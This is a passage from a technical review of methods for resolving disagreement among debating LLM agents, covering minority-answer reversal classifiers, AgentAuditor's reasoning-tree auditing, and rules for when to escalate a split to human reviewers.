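If a system makes $R$ reversals and a share $\pi$ of them is correct, then $C = \pi R$ and $W = (1-\pi)R$, which gives

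$$\text{net gain} = \frac{(2\pi - 1)R}{N}.$$

Reversing majority answers improves accuracy only if more than half of the reversals are correct. The GPT-4o judge recovered 70 correct minority answers, far more than the classifier, but it lost accuracy because 57% of its reversals were wrong. The required share is higher if losing a correct answer is worse than failing to recover one. For example, if it is twice as bad, two thirds of the reversals must be correct.

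The rule assumes one of the two sides is right. If both are wrong, a reversal changes nothing. He and colleagues count the other 511 splits as cases where the majority was right, but their totals make this doubtful. It would mean the agents were right on only 74.2% of the questions without a split, about the same as the majority's 74.5% on questions with one. Agents that all agree are normally right more often than that. More likely, both sides were wrong on some of the 511, so some of the "wrong" reversals did no harm, and always siding with the minority would lower accuracy by less than 19 points.

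### How far to trust the gain

He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark. They tried every value from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the highest net gain, provided that at least 95% of correct majorities survived. But they chose the thresholds on the same predictions they used to report the result. Near the top of that range the system reverses almost nothing, so the procedure can hardly produce a negative net gain. The positive gains on all six benchmarks and in all 20 repetitions with different random seeds are therefore less impressive than they look.

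The thresholds also rest on few cases. The system made only one reversal on WinoGrande (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to), three on TruthfulQA and five on ARC-Challenge. The best single threshold for all six benchmarks gave a net gain of 1.08%, or 19 questions, but it too was chosen from many tried on the same data.

GSM8K accounts for 11 of the 30 questions gained. Arithmetic errors are relatively easy to point out, and the classifier recovered 11 of the 16 correct minorities there without a wrong reversal. On CommonsenseQA, which had the most correct minorities (54), it recovered three and made two wrong reversals. Overall, it recovered 39 of the 175 correct minorities and, after subtracting its errors, gained about a sixth of the possible ten points.

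Using the method on a new kind of question requires split debates with known answers. At the rate seen here, collecting 100 splits means running about 256 labelled debates, and only about 26 of the splits would have a correct minority. The classifier's estimates can't replace this step because they aren't accurate probabilities. The common threshold produced a gain only from 0.61 upwards, whereas with accurate probabilities the best threshold for reversing would be 0.5.

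He and colleagues argue that the classifier beat the GPT-4o judge because it doesn't share the debaters' blind spots. That may be part of the reason, but the comparison is uneven. The classifier learned from labelled examples and left most majority answers unchanged, whereas the judge ruled on every split without that training. GPT-4o's assessments were also mildly useful as features for the classifier. Removing them cut the net gain from +1.71% to +1.43%, while removing the behavioural features cut it to +1.14%.

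In six of the nine wrong reversals, the lone agent was GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted not to change its answer unless it found an error in its own reasoning. Persistence is weaker evidence that an agent is right when the agent has been instructed to persist. A designer who adds an anti-conformity prompt like Free-MAD's should therefore retrain any classifier that relies on persistence.

### Auditing the point where agents diverge

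Minority Sentinel relies mostly on how the agents behaved. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, which instead compares the agents' arguments, and only at the points where they diverge.

1. The system divides each agent's reasoning into short steps and merges steps with similar meanings. This produces a tree in which agents share a path until their reasoning differs.
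2. At each fork, a language model called the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps on every branch, then picks the soundest branch.
3. The system follows that branch to the next fork and returns the answer at the end. It can also keep several branches open, so that one early mistake doesn't eliminate the right answer.

In one example, three agents work out how many pizzas to order. One adds the cheese and pepperoni slices before converting them to pizzas, although the two kinds of pizza are cut into different numbers of slices. Another counts seven people eating instead of six. The auditor rejects both steps, which leaves the third agent's correct answer.

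Merging similar steps turns several copies of one argument into a single branch. The auditor still receives the number of agents supporting each branch, but it is instructed to judge the reasoning and not its popularity. Yang and colleagues also trained it on forks where one branch led to the right answer and another to a wrong one. They balanced these forks so that always choosing the branch with more support wouldn't work.

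With small models from 2024, AgentAuditor beat the majority vote by an average of 3.2 points across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks. On GSM8K, it kept 97.3% of correct majorities and recovered 65.4% of correct minorities. A judge that read the full responses kept 89.6% and recovered only 6.7%. AgentAuditor also used 973 tokens per question, compared with the judge's 1,762. Its gain over the majority vote was smaller with stronger agents. On GSM8K, the gain was 3.3 to 4.1 points with Llama-3.2-3B and 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen2.5-7B.

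AgentAuditor's results on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, show why the break-even rule must be applied carefully. Accuracy rose even though only 25.8% of its reversals produced a correct answer. The reported rates imply the following for every 1,000 questions on which the three agents disagreed.

| | Reversals | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong | Change in accuracy |
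|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading full responses | 492 | 108 | 97 | 287 | +1.1 points |
| AgentAuditor | 503 | 130 | 57 | 316 | +7.3 points |

Most reversals swapped one wrong answer for another. Of the rest, 70% of AgentAuditor's were correct, compared with 53% of the judge's. When both sides can be wrong, reversals raise accuracy as long as corrections outnumber the correct majorities lost, even if corrections are a small share of all reversals.

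Over the whole MuSiQue set, accuracy rose from 29.8% to 34.2%, and an untrained auditor produced more than half of that gain. But for 83% of the questions that the majority vote got wrong, no agent had given the right answer, so choosing among the agents' answers could not have fixed those. Reordering the branches also changed 11.9% of the auditor's decisions, although overall accuracy stayed about the same.

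### Reporting a split or asking a person

When agents disagree, a system can report both answers with their reasons, or pass the question to a person, instead of choosing one answer.

Reporting the split makes most sense when people would disagree too. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano decide whether to remove 1,000 online posts. Each copy's prompt stressed a different concern, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. They single out posts for human review when the copies gave similar reasons but reached different decisions, because the copies then seem to agree about what a post says but differ over which values should decide. A signal based on both reasons and decisions correlated at 0.41 with disagreement among human raters, compared with 0.34 for the vote split alone. The improvement is modest, and similar wording doesn't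 prove that the conflict is about values.

*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) uses the same patterns to choose between deciding, gathering more information and escalating. If the agents understood a post differently, more context might resolve the disagreement. If they differ over values, a single reviewer only adds another value judgement, so it may be better to report both positions.

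When a question has a right answer, the system can give a person a short list of candidates. Wang, Xie and colleagues (*From Debate to Decision*, 2026) ask each agent for a probability for every option and average these across agents. They then use questions with known answers to find a cutoff that the correct option's average probability reaches about 95% of the time. For a new question, the list contains every option that reaches the cutoff. If only one option does, the system gives that answer, and otherwise it asks a person. The 95% is an average over questions like those used to set the cutoff, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular list contains the correct answer.

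The method can catch errors that a vote count can't reveal. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B debated 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions and ended up unanimously wrong on 586. The method flagged 81.9% of those for review, but it also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 unanimous answers that were right. A reviewer would have to check about 1,575 unanimous answers to find 480 errors. A simpler rule, which flags any answer with an average probability below 0.95, would find about 465 errors in 1,385 checks, but it doesn't supply a list of candidates.

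The share of questions sent to a person varies widely by subject. In law, the cutoff was so low (0.003 in the last round) that the average list had 6.9 of the ten options, and 93.8% of questions went to a person. In mathematics, almost no questions went to a person, but the method missed 31 of the 35 unanimous errors.

Whether a review is worth its cost depends on what an error would cost. Let $q$ be the probability that the system's answer is right, $L$ the loss from an error, $c$ the cost of a review and $r$ the probability that the answer is still wrong after review. Accepting the answer has an expected loss of $(1-q)L$, and reviewing it costs $c + rL$. As *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows, review is cheaper when

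$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}.$$

Suppose a review costs $5 and leaves an error 10% of the time. If an error costs $100, review pays whenever the answer is less than 85% likely to be right. If an error costs $20, the limit falls to 65%, and if it costs $5, review never pays.

In Wang and colleagues' debates, the flagged unanimous answers were right about 70% of the time. If the reviewer is again wrong 10% of the time, reviewing these answers is worthwhile if avoiding one mistake is worth more than about five reviews. The unflagged unanimous answers were wrong only 4.3% of the time, so having the same reviewer check them would add errors. The reviewer's real error rate may be higher on questions that mislead three models, especially if the reviewer sees the models' answer first.

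When there are more doubtful answers than reviewers can handle, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) recommends starting with those where review saves the most, which aren't always the most doubtful. For example, with the same reviewer, checking an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong saves $15 on average if an error costs $100, while checking one with a 60% chance saves only $5 on average if an error costs $20.
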